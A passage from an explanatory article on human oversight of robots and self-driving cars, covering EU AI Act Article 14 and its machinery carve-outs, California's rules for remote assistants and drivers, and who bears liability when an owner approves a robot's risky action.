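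Specialists also need the complete record. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part where the car dragged the pedestrian.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them for unexpected behaviour, override their decisions, stop them safely and stay aware of automation bias. A robot that only lets people answer its own yes-or-no questions would not meet this standard, because an overseer has to be able to act without being asked.

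Many robots will not have to meet the EU's human oversight requirement. A robot's AI can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, but only if the AI is a safety component or itself the product, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which rules out software meant purely for convenience or assistance. But a component still counts as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people or property. It is therefore unclear how the definition applies to software that fetches mugs, which exists for convenience but could break glass next to a child.

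The amendments also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery, which includes most robots. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's separate law on machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

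| Robot | Where its oversight duties come from | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that also evaluates workers' performance | Article 14, because of how the employer uses it | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot that needs outside approval as a medical device | Article 14, because of the type of product | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot classed as machinery, with high-risk AI | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
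| Home robot whose AI isn't high-risk | No duty under Article 14 | n/a |

Even then, a surgical robot model that is on the market before the new rules apply to it can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so general safety requirements for robots will take effect before those on AI oversight.

The rules on who may act as overseer are weaker still for most robots. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't apply to people who use a system privately at home, and the European Union didn't include it among the provisions it told the Commission to carry over into machinery law. Unless the Commission goes further, the AI rules wouldn't require the person who answers a factory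 robot's questions to know anything about the robot, even if its stop control and query system were well designed. Workplace safety law may fill some of that gap for employees, but not for a family with a home robot.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, are much more detailed about the people who answer. They distinguish a remote driver, who controls the vehicle in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives it information, advice or a new goal. Both need a driver's licence, and both must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

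For test vehicles, the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) allows a company to assign a request for help only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request. Training must cover the driving system, the tools and when to pass a problem on to someone else, and the company must assess what people have learned. It must also tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available. A home robot company could adopt the same approach, so that someone certified only to identify kitchen objects couldn't approve a grip on hot glass.

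The rules do less about fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks can drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. The California State Assembly points out that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, while taxi drivers in the state must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour, so even the truck limit does not guarantee that a driver will be alert when a vehicle needs help.

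California police can now send a company a notice when its autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says this power takes effect from 1 July 2026 and companies have 72 hours to respond. The notice carries no set penalty, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the company to pass it on. Relying on a robot to report its own failures has the same weakness. The DMV does have new ways to act on what it learns, such as shrinking a company's fleet or limiting where and when its vehicles operate.

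A further law will tighten the rules for autonomous vehicles from 1 July 2028, though neither it nor the current rules cover kitchen robots. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law governs where remote drivers can be located and how they are licensed, requires technicians who can go to a stuck vehicle, and makes companies notify local governments when a whole fleet has a problem. For now, a foreign driver's licence is enough, so remote staff can work abroad.

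### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Suppose a robot asks its owner, "The mug is slipping. Can I hold it tighter?" The owner says yes, the mug's thin glass breaks, and a piece cuts a guest. The owner approved the tighter grip, but the manufacturer built a robot that asked someone who couldn't see the grip force or know how much the glass could withstand.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they weren't negligent. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, and it is easy to foresee an owner hurriedly saying yes to a robot's confusing question. If a defective robot then harms a guest, the manufacturer can't reduce the guest's compensation because the owner also made a mistake. It may owe the owner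 less for the owner's own injuries if the owner was at fault. The guest would still have to show that the robot was defective, and could perhaps also sue the owner for negligence under national law.

Criminal law can treat the person more harshly than the company. After the Uber crash, prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. A robot that asks permission before every risky action could put its owner in the same position. The owner would have a long record of approving actions without a real chance to judge any of them.

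A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they could have known. Owners can reasonably answer for their choice of mug, or for ignoring a clear warning that a child was nearby. The manufacturer should answer for the grip, and for the decision to ask an untrained person about it. When a company's remote operator approves the grip, the company that trained the operator and set the workload should normally be responsible.

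To apply such a rule, a court would need to know what the person saw as well as what they said. The robot should record the question, the picture that came with it, any suggested answer and the time the person had to respond. A yes to "Can I hold it tighter?" means something different if the screen also showed a warning that the glass might break.
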